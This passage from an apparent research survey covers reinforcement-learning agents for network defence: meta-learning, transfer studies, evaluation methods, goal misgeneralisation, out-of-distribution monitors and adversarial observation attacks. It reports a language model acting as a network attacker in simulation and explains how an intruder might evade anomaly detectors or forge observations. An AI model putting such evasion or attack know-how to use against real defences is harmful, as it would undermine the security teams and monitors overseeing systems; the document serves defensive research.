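If the agent instead faces an unfamiliar task with c = 10, one step moves θ from 2 to 6 and reduces the loss from 32 to 8. The loss falls by the same proportion as on a familiar task, but the remaining loss is 16 times as large. Reducing it to 0.5 would take two more steps, each with new support data.

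Ordinary training on both tasks together would also settle at θ = 2. The two methods give different results when one task is easier to correct than the other. Suppose the second task's loss doubles to (θ − 4)². Its gradient is now 2(θ − 4), so one inner step lands on 4 from any starting point. MAML therefore settles at θ = 0, where the first task needs no correction and the second needs one step. Ordinary training settles at about 2.67, and one inner step from there leaves a loss of 0.89 on the first task.

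A defender trained with MAML may perform badly while it collects its support data, because the MAML objective includes only the loss after adaptation. Before the inner step, MAML's loss on the second task is 16, compared with 1.78 after ordinary training.

### Reptile, memory and task inference

Nichol and colleagues introduced a simpler method, Reptile. It takes several ordinary training steps on one task, which lead to weights θ̃, and then moves the starting point a fraction ε of the way there:

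θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile needs no second derivatives and no separate query data. With only one inner step per task, it is the same as ordinary training on all the tasks together. Nichol and colleagues show that with more steps, the update also favours weights from which learning on one batch of a task's data improves results on other batches from that task. In the modified example, Reptile with many small inner steps would settle near θ = 2, midway between the two solutions, whereas MAML gives θ = 0.

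In one demonstration of Reptile, a network had to reproduce sine waves of random height and position. The waves average out to zero, so ordinary training on all of them mostly teaches the network to output zero. After Reptile training, the network could closely reproduce a new wave with 32 gradient steps on ten of its points.

A third approach keeps the weights fixed after training and adapts through memory. The agent's network is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries an internal record from one step to the next. During training, this record persists across several episodes of the same task, so the agent can learn to use early experience in later decisions. For instance, a defender might notice that port scans on this network usually come from an administrator and stop reacting to them. The agent can begin adapting within its first episode. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) names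 the RL² algorithm as the standard example.

Adapting through memory may be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Nichol and colleagues argue that MAML generalises better because it can always fall back on gradient descent, a sensible learning rule in most situations. A recurrent agent has only the rule it learned in training. In the one-weight example, the gradient step still helped when c was 10.

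Other agents infer which task they face and pass that estimate to the policy along with the observation. The estimate works like the belief in the water-plant study, except that the hidden quantity is the task itself, such as the type of attacker. CardiffUni's hand-written rule for choosing between its two policies is a crude version of this method. The method can fail when the agent faces a task it doesn't know. For example, an agent that knew only c = 0 and c = 4 would mistake c = 10 for c = 4, set θ to 4 and incur a loss of 18, whereas one gradient step from θ = 2 would reduce the loss to 8.

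### Transfer without adaptation

Some methods prepare an agent for new conditions without support data or any learning on the new task. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy on many randomly altered versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real system will look like one more variation. But unless the agent can tell from its observations which version it is in, the policy has to be a compromise. In the original one-weight example, it would stay at θ = 2 and have a loss of 2 on both tasks.

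The alternative is to remove irrelevant differences from the observations, as Nyberg and colleagues did by leaving out machines' names. If an administrator gives every machine a new network address, a policy trained to protect a particular address will protect the wrong machine, or none. A policy that instead uses descriptions such as "database server, connected to three office computers" doesn't need to relearn anything when the addresses change.

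*Entity-based* policies extend this idea to networks of different sizes. They take a list of machine descriptions as input and score the possible actions for each machine. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson (2024) built such a policy from a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and trained it in Yawning Titan. It did significantly better than a standard neural network when both trained on varied network layouts, and equally well when both trained on a single layout.

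A description of a network can omit details that a policy needs. If a payroll server and a test server run the same services, a policy given only a list of services will treat them alike. A better description of the network also can't prepare a defender for a new kind of attack. KEEP represents its network as a graph so that it can handle different layouts, but this didn't protect it from the new attacker actions described earlier.

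### The NetSecGame study

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares how well most of these approaches handle a very small change, new addresses on the same network. The agents play the attacker in NetSecGame, which simulates a company network with five office computers and five servers. The attacker starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to find certain data and send it out of the network. The learned agents trained on five versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. Every agent then faced a sixth with new addresses.

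| Attacker | Training episodes | Average steps per episode | Win rate on the sixth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 98 | 6.0% |
| DDQN with text encoder | Not stated | 100 | 0% |
| DQN, one memory | 5,000 | 99 | 2.1% |
| DQN, two memories | 5,000 | 98 | 3.1% |
| Reptile | 100,000 | 99 | 2.8% |
| MAML | 100,000 | 85 | 40.0% |
| Language model with smaller action models | Recorded games | 58 | 51.6% |
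| Address-free Q-learning | 331,000 | 67 | 65.5% |
| Prompted language model | None | 31 | 95% |

Only MAML and Reptile could learn on the sixth network. Each played 150 support episodes there, in three batches of 50 with an update after each batch, and then 350 episodes that counted towards its score. They used the same inputs and inner loop, but only MAML reached a useful level. Reptile's win rate rose and fell throughout training without lasting improvement, and it finished below the random attacker. Lukáš and colleagues measured MAML's win rate only after the 150 support episodes, so it is unclear how much of the 40% came from adapting and how much MAML could already do.

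New addresses can't easily explain why DQN failed on the sixth network. DQN, MAML and Reptile all receive the same 12 features, such as how many services a machine runs, and none of the features is an address. To these agents, the sixth network should look much like the other five. Lukáš and colleagues also report that the simpler DQN agent did about as badly on a familiar network, so it seems to have learned poorly in the first place. DQN agents that trained and tested on a single network won 25% to 35% of the time.

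DDQN, a variant of DQN, did receive addresses, in a text description that a language-model encoder turned into numbers. When Lukáš and colleagues encoded situations from the same network under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters. This supports their explanation that the agent treated a renumbered network as an entirely different one. But they report conflicting win rates for DDQN on the five training networks, 100% on all five in the results section and zero in a later section. If the 100% figure is right, DDQN's zero on the sixth network is the clearest failure of transfer in the study. If the later figure is right, the agent never learned the task, and its result on the sixth network is not evidence about the effect of addresses.

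The address-free agent labels each machine by the services found on it and learns the value of each action for those labels. Its 65.5% win rate is an average over 100 test runs with different random seeds. The agent also had hand-written filters that removed pointless actions and an extra penalty whenever an action changed nothing, so the win rate can't be credited to the labels alone. When several machines share a label, the agent usually picks one at random, which may be one reason its wins took 50 steps on average.

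The prompted language model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without any training on the game, it received the rules, the current situation and its last ten actions at each step, and it won 250 of 263 episodes. Twelve of the 13 losses came from using up its allowance of invalid actions. The study reports the win rate as 95% ± 22 and takes the large spread as a sign that the agent is sensitive to chance. But any yes-or-no outcome with a 95% success rate has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The standard error of the win rate is only about 1.3 points.

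The agents had different advantages. The language model had general knowledge from its earlier training and used far more computation per decision. MAML and Reptile had 150 practice episodes on the test network, the address-free agent had hand-written rules, and DDQN knew the full list of possible actions in advance. Lukáš and colleagues therefore advise comparing complete designs rather than crediting any single component. The study also used only one scenario and one held-out address range, with no defender responding to the attacks. It is reasonable evidence that a capable language model can handle renumbering, but much weaker evidence about how MAML compares with address-free learning in general.

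### The GAP study

Zhou and colleagues combined domain randomisation with MAML in GAP, a framework for penetration testing. They used 20 virtual machines, each running software with one known flaw. An agent first trained on a machine and recorded what it observed. A language model then wrote variations on that record, changing details such as the operating system and services, and human experts checked that the variations were plausible. The researchers then used MAML to train the agent on them.

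In the first test, each agent faced three copies of its original machine with the same flaw but a different configuration, and could not learn from them. April is an earlier framework from the same group.

| Training method | Success rate | Drop in return from original to altered machines |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14% | 990 |
| PPO | 44% | 624 |
| GAP, 3 variations | 83% | 172 |
| GAP, 5 variations | 92% | 52 |
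| GAP, 8 variations | 91% | 61 |

The improvement is large, but it may come entirely from the varied training, since the agents didn't adapt during this test. April and PPO trained only on the original machine. Measuring MAML's contribution would require training PPO on the same variations without MAML, and Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison.

The second test did involve adaptation. Each agent moved to a machine with a different flaw and trained there for 500 episodes. GAP's initial performance was 589 points, compared with 367 for April, 130 for PPO and 47 for an agent with no earlier training. Training took an average of 2,429 seconds for GAP, 3,129 for April and 4,045 for the agent with no earlier training. GAP therefore took 40% less time than that agent, not counting GAP's earlier training. Zhou and colleagues describe their machines as somewhat idealised because they leave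 out complications such as decoy systems.

### What adaptation costs a defender

An attacker can often practise. Lukáš and colleagues suggest that MAML would suit a campaign against many similar victims, in which each intrusion provides experience for the next. A defender's support episodes are intrusions that it has to handle before it has adapted, and no organisation would allow 150 of them on its live network to train its defences.

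The defender would have to rehearse on a copy of the network, and the time this takes depends on the length of an episode. On the test network that Nyberg and colleagues used, an episode lasts two hours and the restored machines need half an hour to settle beforehand, so 150 episodes would take almost 16 days on one copy. With the eight-minute episodes and eight parallel copies in Du and Kiekintveld's study, 150 episodes would take two and a half hours, plus the time for resets. Rehearsing is practical before a planned change to a network, but it would usually be too slow during an incident. The attackers on the copy might also behave differently from the actual intruder.

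A copy also makes it possible to measure the return of each support episode, which MAML needs for its inner step. A live defender can't measure it because it doesn't know which machines an intruder controls. The basic method can't use logs of past incidents instead, because they record the behaviour of a different policy. Nyberg and colleagues suggest two approaches they haven't tested: training in a simulator and then refining the policy with data from the real network, or using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records.

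Agents that adapt through memory need neither weight updates nor separate rehearsals, so they look better suited to live incidents. They still need to see some of an intruder's behaviour before they can adjust to it, and the intruder may be able to plant misleading evidence, as with any support data.

Some adaptation doesn't require an attacker. Nyberg and colleagues measured their false-alert rate by running the network without one. A security team could do the same on its own network, then train the defender in a simulator set to that rate. The rate Nyberg and colleagues used in training was too low, so a more accurate one might have improved their policy further.

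### Choosing the training tasks

Finn and colleagues point out that meta-learning treats whole tasks as training examples. The agents in the NetSecGame study therefore had only five examples, one for each network, however many episodes they played. The networks differed only in their addresses, which MAML's inputs did not include, so MAML had little variety from which to learn how to adapt. More varied networks might have tested it better.

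Training on more varied tasks can worsen results on familiar ones. If the original one-weight example includes c = 10 as a third training task, MAML's starting point moves from 2 to about 4.67. The loss after one inner step then falls from 8 to 3.6 on c = 10, but rises from 0.5 to 2.7 on c = 0. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how likely each task is and how much harm a failure would do. More variations of the same kind may also stop helping, as GAP's results for five and eight variations suggest.

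Designers can sensibly choose tasks by listing the changes the defender is likely to face, such as new servers, more false alerts, or intruders who enter from a different place. Nyberg and colleagues varied the attacker's strategy, its entry point and the network layout in training. Changes that don't alter a good description of the network, such as new addresses, don't need their own tasks. Designers should also keep some whole tasks out of training for testing, because new episodes on a familiar network can't show whether the agent adapts to an unfamiliar one.

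The amount of support data used in training should match what the defender will have after deployment. In the NetSecGame study, MAML's inner loop used 30 episodes per network in training and 150 in testing. If a security team can run only five practice episodes, the outer loop should optimize the starting point for performance after five.

### Evidence from defence

The NetSecGame and GAP results are about attackers, while experiments on transfer in network defence have mostly tested better representations without meta-learning. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, used CAGE 4, whose network segments differ in size. Their system, TERLA, converts any segment into a fixed-length summary. The policy then chooses a type of action, such as restoring a machine, and a fixed rule applies it to the machine with the most or least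 worrying alerts.

A single TERLA policy trained and used in every segment averaged −2,048 over 100 episodes. Separate TERLA policies for each segment averaged −2,773, ordinary PPO agents −2,825 and agents that did nothing −6,650. Dudman and Bull attribute the single policy's faster learning to the experience it gained across segments. The single policy acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO. But it was tested in the same simulator and on the same segments it had trained on, so the result shows that one policy can serve segments of different sizes, which is easier than defending an unfamiliar network. Its score is also much worse than the −187 that Rice and colleagues measured for KEEP in CAGE 4.

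*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a harder test, in which a graph-based agent defended networks it had never encountered against attackers with new behaviour. It outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods by a wide margin in many of the environments. Nyberg and colleagues ran their simulator-trained policies on virtual machines without retraining. In each episode they removed a random subset of the same three machines, which did not significantly change any agent's results. This was a mild change, since none of the three was on the guided attacker's route.

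The evidence is less encouraging when the attacks change. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) cites experiments in CAGE 2 in which combinations of policies still did considerably worse when the attacks and network features were unfamiliar. When Potteiger and colleagues gave the attacker new actions, KEEP recovered only after further training against them.

None of these defenders used MAML, Reptile or a memory trained across tasks, so it is unknown whether meta-learning would have shortened that recovery. Researchers could test this with Potteiger and colleagues' setup. They could meta-train KEEP against attackers with various sets of actions, hold one set back, and count how many episodes KEEP needs to recover when it faces an attacker with that set. They should also record its losses during those episodes, since a live network would incur them.

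## Testing the agent under changed conditions

A high score in the training simulator is evidence only about the conditions in that simulator. Those conditions change on a working network, and four kinds of change need separate tests.

A change in *observations* affects what the agent receives but not the network. An update to the monitoring software might halve the number of alerts, or alerts might start arriving a minute late. A change in *dynamics* affects what actions do. Restoring a server might take ten minutes instead of two after the backups move to another site. A change in the *opponent* is formally a change in dynamics, because a POMDP includes the attacker's behaviour in its transition probabilities. It needs its own tests because an attacker, unlike a software update, can look for the change that does the most harm. A change in the *goal* affects which outcomes the organisation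 wants. If a company moves its payroll system to another server, the policy may keep defending the old server.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that does badly in new conditions may have lost its competence (capability misgeneralisation), or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation). *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this distinction to Langosco and colleagues (2022).

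Suppose the critical service runs on the last machine in the list in every training network. The rules "protect the critical service" and "protect the last machine" then lead to the same actions and rewards, so training favours neither. If an administrator later moves the service to another machine, an agent that learned the second rule will place decoys and remove intruders as skilfully as before, but it will still be protecting the last machine. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct and would have penalised this behaviour if the agent had trained in the new network.

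*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines which training objectives allow an agent to learn the wrong goal. Ordinary training maximises the average return, and a policy with the wrong goal can come very close to the maximum. Suppose the service an agent should protect runs on the last machine in 99% of training networks, and the agent earns 1 for protecting it and 0 otherwise. A policy that always protects the last machine averages 0.99, which is 1% below the best possible return.

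The alternative is *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a given network is the best return available there minus the return the policy earns, and the aim of training is to find the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This objective rules out the last-machine policy, which has the maximum regret of 1 in the rare networks. In experiments on simulated grid worlds, domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation, while regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

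Neither objective helps if the service runs on the last machine in every training network, because the wrong policy then has zero regret. Testers should list the features that never varied in training, such as the position of the critical server, and vary them in testing. They should also record which machines the agent protects, since a low score alone doesn't show whether the agent lost its skill or kept the wrong goal.

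### The review of 66 papers

Published research often leaves out the tests that would expose such failures. To select their 66 papers, McFadden and colleagues started with 1,603 from three academic search engines. They kept the 363 that had appeared at a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year, then screened these for topic, language and length. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 faults ("pitfalls" in the review) and marked each fault as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

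| Pitfall | Papers where present | Partly present | Total of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had converged | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Training settings not reported | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| Partial observability not dealt with | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Decision problem not fully specified | 4 | 35 | 39 |
| Changing conditions not dealt with | 23 | 13 | 36 |
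| Source of the improvement unclear | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| No case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| Environment too simple | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Decision problem wrongly modelled | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. When only fully present pitfalls are counted, the average falls to about 3.0 and the most common pitfall becomes the failure to analyse variation between training runs. Several pitfalls are omissions from the write-up. For example, a policy may have converged even if the paper doesn't include a learning curve.

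Thirty-six papers did not fully deal with changing conditions, most often because they assumed that other actors, such as the attacker, behave in a fixed way. The review excluded systems in which several agents learn, so it may under-represent research on adaptive attackers.

### Changing the move order, the attacker and the websites

McFadden and colleagues also measured how much some of these pitfalls matter. In MiniCAGE, they trained defenders with one order of moves and tested them with others. Scores nearer zero are better:

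| Order in training | Test: attacker first | Test: defender first | Test: random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The score of the defender trained to move first fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when the attacker moved first, while the defender trained to move second lost little when it moved first. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it may come from the rules of the game. A defender that moves first can rely on removal, which, as described earlier, often comes too late when the attacker moves first. Restoration works in either order, so a defender that has learned to rely on it loses little when the order changes.

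On the random-order test, the defender trained with the attacker first did clearly better than the one trained on random order (−18.3 against −24.6, with confidence intervals that don't overlap). In this case, training on the harder condition produced a better all-round defender than training on a mixture.

Sources disagree about whether the defender or the attacker moves first in the original order. The defender does in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) and in the main text of McFadden and colleagues' paper, but the attacker does in that paper's appendix. Hicks and colleagues advise anyone who keeps a turn-based simulator to test how sensitive the policies are to the order.

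In the next experiment the defender always moved first and the attacker changed:

| Attacker in training | Test: B-line | Test: Meander | Test: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The score of the defender trained against B-line, the direct attacker, fell from −19.0 to −104.1 when it faced the wandering Meander. McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture of attackers reduces such losses. The mixed defender did beat each specialist, trained against a single attacker, when the specialist faced the attacker it had not trained against, but it did worse than each specialist against that specialist's own attacker. On the mixture test, it beat the B-line specialist by only 1.2 points, well within the error bars (about ±5 points on one score and ±9 on the other). Its worst result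 (−79.2) was also no better than the Meander specialist's (−79.0).

All these defenders may have been weak against Meander to begin with. The specialist lost 61 points to it, while the leading CAGE 2 entry lost 16 or 17 in the original simulator. The two simulators differ, but better training might still change the comparison.

A third experiment used SQIRL, an agent that looks for SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker insert database commands into a website's input. Some websites sanitise input by filtering out or altering dangerous text. Agents trained on both kinds of website found 88.5% of the unsanitised flaws but only 41.1% of the sanitised ones. Agents trained only on unsanitised flaws found 88.7% of the unsanitised flaws and 29.8% of the sanitised ones. The two kinds of agent would therefore have scored almost the same on a test without sanitised flaws.

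Most of the fall from 88.5% to 41.1% must be because sanitised flaws are harder to find, since the agents that scored 41.1% had trained on them. The effect of unfamiliar conditions is closer to the difference between 41.1% and 29.8%, or 11.3 percentage points. Judging from the confidence intervals, this difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Testers need to include an agent trained on the new conditions to separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

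### A test procedure

Testers should start with several independently trained agents, because identical settings can produce very different policies. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Each run counts as one observation, however many episodes it is tested on. Suppose five runs have average scores of −18, −20, −22, −25 and −40. The 95% confidence interval for their mean of −25 extends about 11 points either side. If the testers instead pooled 1,000 episodes from each run, with a standard deviation of 15 across episodes, and treated all 5,000 as independent, the interval would shrink to 0.4 points either side and greatly overstate what they know about the next training run.

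Evaluators should also check that performance has levelled off during training. McFadden and colleagues trained MiniCAGE defenders with four sets of settings, 20 times each. After 2.5 million steps, performance had roughly levelled off with two sets and was still improving with the other two, so a comparison at that point would partly measure how fast the defenders learn.

The baselines should include random actions as well as the hand-written rule recommended earlier. In AutoRobust, an environment in which an agent edits records of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classifies them as harmless, random edits did well. Much of the trained agents' success therefore came from the actions available to them rather than from training.

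An average can conceal rare disasters, so testers should also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR) introduced earlier, the average of the worst results. Take two defenders with these invented scores over ten episodes:

- Defender A: −12, −13, −13, −14, −14, −15, −15, −16, −38, −90
- Defender B: −22, −23, −24, −25, −26, −26, −27, −27, −29, −31

A has the better average, −24 against −26. For the worst 20% of cases, the CVaR is the average of the two lowest scores, which is −64 for A and −30 for B. B is the better choice for an organisation that could survive moderate losses but not severe ones. Reliable estimates need far more data than this. A CVaR for the worst 5% would average 50 episodes out of 1,000, but would rest on a single training run out of 20.

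The main test is a grid like the two above, with training conditions in the rows and test conditions in the columns. For a network defender, the columns might include a higher false-alert rate, delayed alerts, slower restorations, a new layout and a critical server in a new position. They should also include renumbered machines, because some agents did badly in the address-change experiment. Testers should reserve some conditions, particularly some of the attackers, for the final test and keep them out of training and tuning. A held-out scripted attacker is a weak test on its own, so at least one attacker should train against the finished defender.

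Evaluators also need a record of what the agent did, not only its score. Claypoole and colleagues reran the official CAGE 2 test, which uses three episode lengths for each of three attackers, on CardiffUni and on the third-place entry, Mindrake. Their results broadly matched the official ones, though the exact figures differed. They also recorded the true state of each machine before and after every action. About 56% of CardiffUni's actions were removals. Removal can clear an intruder only if the intruder has user-level access, and removals from machines in that state made up just 0.26% of all the agent's actions, or fewer than one removal in 200.

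The score doesn't reflect this because removal carries no penalty in CAGE 2. On a real network, repeatedly trying to remove programs from healthy machines might interrupt people's work. Claypoole and colleagues also found that 65–70% of restorations were on machines where removal would have worked just as well and avoided the penalty for restoring. The ground-truth score described earlier, which counts compromised machines, wouldn't reflect either problem.

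Testers should repeat part of the grid on an emulated system, because tests in a simulator can't measure the part of the simulation-to-reality gap that the simulator itself causes. Hicks and colleagues cite a British project that moved an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and hardware. The transfer had some success, but only after considerable engineering work. Since emulation is slow, testers could start with the conditions in which the agent did worst and those they least trust the simulator to reproduce.

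### What a clean test can establish

If a defender's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so testers who see no errors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. More generally, n trials without an error give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate.

A defender that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so an error rate of 0.3% would mean about nine errors a day. The test can't rule out that many errors, though it doesn't show that they will happen. Lowering the limit to one error a day would take about 8,600 error-free trials, and lowering it to one a year would take about 3.2 million. A fast simulator can run that many, but one emulated network with 30-second steps would need three years.

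The trials also have to be independent, and decisions in the same episode usually aren't, because they share an attacker and a history. If 1,000 clean decisions come from only ten episodes, the cautious approach is to count them as ten trials, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 26% of episodes. If each trial is a full episode of 100 steps, 1,000 clean trials lower that limit to 0.3%. With 30-second steps, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about one failed episode every 12 days.

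An adversary can invalidate even a correctly calculated limit. The limit holds only if future situations arise with the same probabilities as the test situations, but an attacker looks for the situations in which the defender fails. Suppose the defender fails in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random situations has a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the defender would need about 10,000 random attempts on average to find it, and probably fewer if they used failed attempts to guide later ones. The attacker may then be able to recreate the situation at will, so the failure rate could rise from 0.01% to nearly 100% without any change in the defender.

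If, in Potteiger and colleagues' tests of CardiffUni, the B-line and Meander scripts never disrupted the operational server in 1,000 episodes each, the failure rate against each script is below 0.3% of episodes with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to the trained attacker described earlier, which disrupted the server in most steps.

When an attacker adapts, testers can report how hard they searched for successful attacks, for example how many attackers they trained and for how long, along with how much harm the best attacker did. They can't infer a failure rate from this search, because a better attacker might still succeed.

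### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Because tests can't cover every change, researchers have built monitors that warn when an agent's surroundings no longer resemble those it was trained in. This is usually called *out-of-distribution detection*. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built one such monitor for a CAGE 2 defender. They recorded 10,000 episodes against each scripted attacker, about a million steps, and noted which observations followed each combination of observation and action. The monitor raises an alarm when a transition occurs that is not in the record.

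The monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 new episodes against Meander and one of 1,000 against B-line, both familiar attackers. When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line during an episode, the monitor usually detected the change at the next step. When a safe response restored the affected machine, the monitor flagged zero to two transitions per episode, so it may have missed some switches.

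The monitor works only with the strictest setting, which flags only transitions it has never seen. When Samaddar and colleagues also flagged transitions with a recorded probability below one in 100,000, the monitor flagged all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B-line ones, because a single rare transition among an episode's 100 is enough to flag it. A real network has ordinary users and far more varied alerts, so harmless transitions that the monitor has never seen would probably be much more common.

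Other detectors learn to predict the next observation, or summarise recent observations, and give each step a score for how unusual it is. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of disturbance. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a disturbed step a higher score than an undisturbed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best AUROC for sensor noise was 0.999. For delayed observations it was only 0.697, because each delayed reading had been accurate a few steps earlier and looked normal on its own. The hardest disturbance to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.636, changed the lander's movement only after one particular action. No detector was best for every disturbance.

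A detector with a good AUROC can still raise an alarm late. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm, because its alarm threshold was the highest score it gave during normal operation. A detector with an average AUROC of 0.839 took 49 steps.

The same researchers tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). Their new detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, and took about 11 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold produced false alarms on about 5% of normal steps. A defender that decides every 30 seconds would raise about 144 false alarms a day at that rate. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps, the detector flagged 12.8% of normal ones, which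 would mean about 370 false alarms a day. The tasks were games and simulated robots, so the rates on a network could be quite different, but a security team would need much lower rates than these.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing detectors, which compares scores before and after a disturbance in the same episode. When they labelled the later part of normal episodes as disturbed, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a disturbance, because scores tend to drift as an episode goes on. To avoid this, the researchers compared each disturbed step with the same moment in a normal episode. In the earlier moon-lander study, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under this comparison.

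Making detectors more complex seems to add little. The new detector compares a forward prediction with a backward one, but the forward prediction alone did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used just two statistics, an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. Its detector matched or beat more elaborate ones with about one six-hundredth of the computation. DEXTER, one of the elaborate designs, extracts many features from recent observations. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER and reported that it outperformed the leading detectors of the time, but in Mittag and colleagues' comparison it scored slightly below an older method that predicts the next state (0.905 against 0.917).

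All these detectors measure how unusual a situation is, not how dangerous it is. A harmless software update can set off alarms. If the critical service moves to another machine and the alerts look the same as before, a detector will miss the change while the agent defends the wrong server. An intruder may also be able to avoid detection by keeping to familiar behaviour. Testers should therefore include the detector when they train an attacker against the finished defender, and reward that attacker for reaching its target without setting off an alarm.

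## How an attacker can manipulate the agent

An intruder who faces a learned defender can attack the network, the defender, or both. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that an attacker can act on any part of the decision process, from what the agent observes to how its environment responds. The access required depends on the attack. An attacker must control a source of alerts to forge them, and needs access to a policy's training or stored weights to plant hidden behaviour in it. An intruder with neither kind of access can still influence the agent through ordinary network activity, because the agent reacts to it.

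### False observations

A small change to an observation can change an agent's action even when the true situation stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed this on four Atari games, using policies trained with three algorithms, including DQN. The standard model of the problem is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent a different state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment continues from s. A POMDP doesn't cover this case, because its observation probabilities are fixed, while an attacker picks whichever observation does the most harm.

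The *worst-case value* of a policy π is the return it can expect against the best such attacker:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [r + γṼ(s′)]

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the values converge when the formula is applied repeatedly, starting from any guess for Ṽ.

Suppose a host is clean or compromised with equal probability at each step, whatever the defender does. The defender earns 1 for waiting when the host is clean or restoring it when it is compromised, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can make either state look like the other. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a policy that always follows its observation earns 100 without an attack and 0 under attack. Choosing at random earns 50 in both cases. A policy that follows its observation 90% of the time earns 90 without an attack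 and 10 under attack, so in this game any protection against the attacker lowers performance when there is no attack.

The game also has no policy that is best in every state. Always waiting is best when the host is clean, and always restoring is best when it is compromised, but against this attacker no policy that uses only the current observation can do as well as each of them in its own state. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in general, a policy that is best in every state may not exist.

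Many attacks use the victim's own weights or value estimates, but an attacker can work with much less information. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that attacks designed for one learning algorithm also work on agents trained with others. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used only 20 recordings of safe behaviour to attack controllers for simulated cars and drones. From these recordings and practice in a similar simulator, they built a substitute for the controller, a model of how its surroundings respond, and an estimate of which situations it avoids. They used these models to choose misleading sensor readings without querying the victim.

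The attack caused more safety violations than every other method with the same access in 12 of 15 conditions. In seven of those 12, it also did better than attacks that used the victim's value estimates. The attacker still had to read and alter the sensor data at every step, which is demanding. But the result suggests that keeping a policy's weights secret gives little protection if recordings of its behaviour are public.

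Robot studies usually let the attacker change every reading by up to the same small amount. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) instead gives each reading its own limit, which can depend on the state. This suits networks better, because an intruder who controls an office computer may be able to forge all of that computer's alerts and none of the server's. Network observations are also often yes-or-no values, as in CAGE 2, so even the smallest change reverses the value.

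### Defending the observations

One defence adds a penalty during training whenever a permitted change to the observation would change the policy's action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on how much return an attacker can then take away:

J(π) − J(π under attack) ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² · D

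R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. D measures how far the attacker can shift the action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. If an attack moves 5% of the probability from restoring to waiting, D is 0.05.

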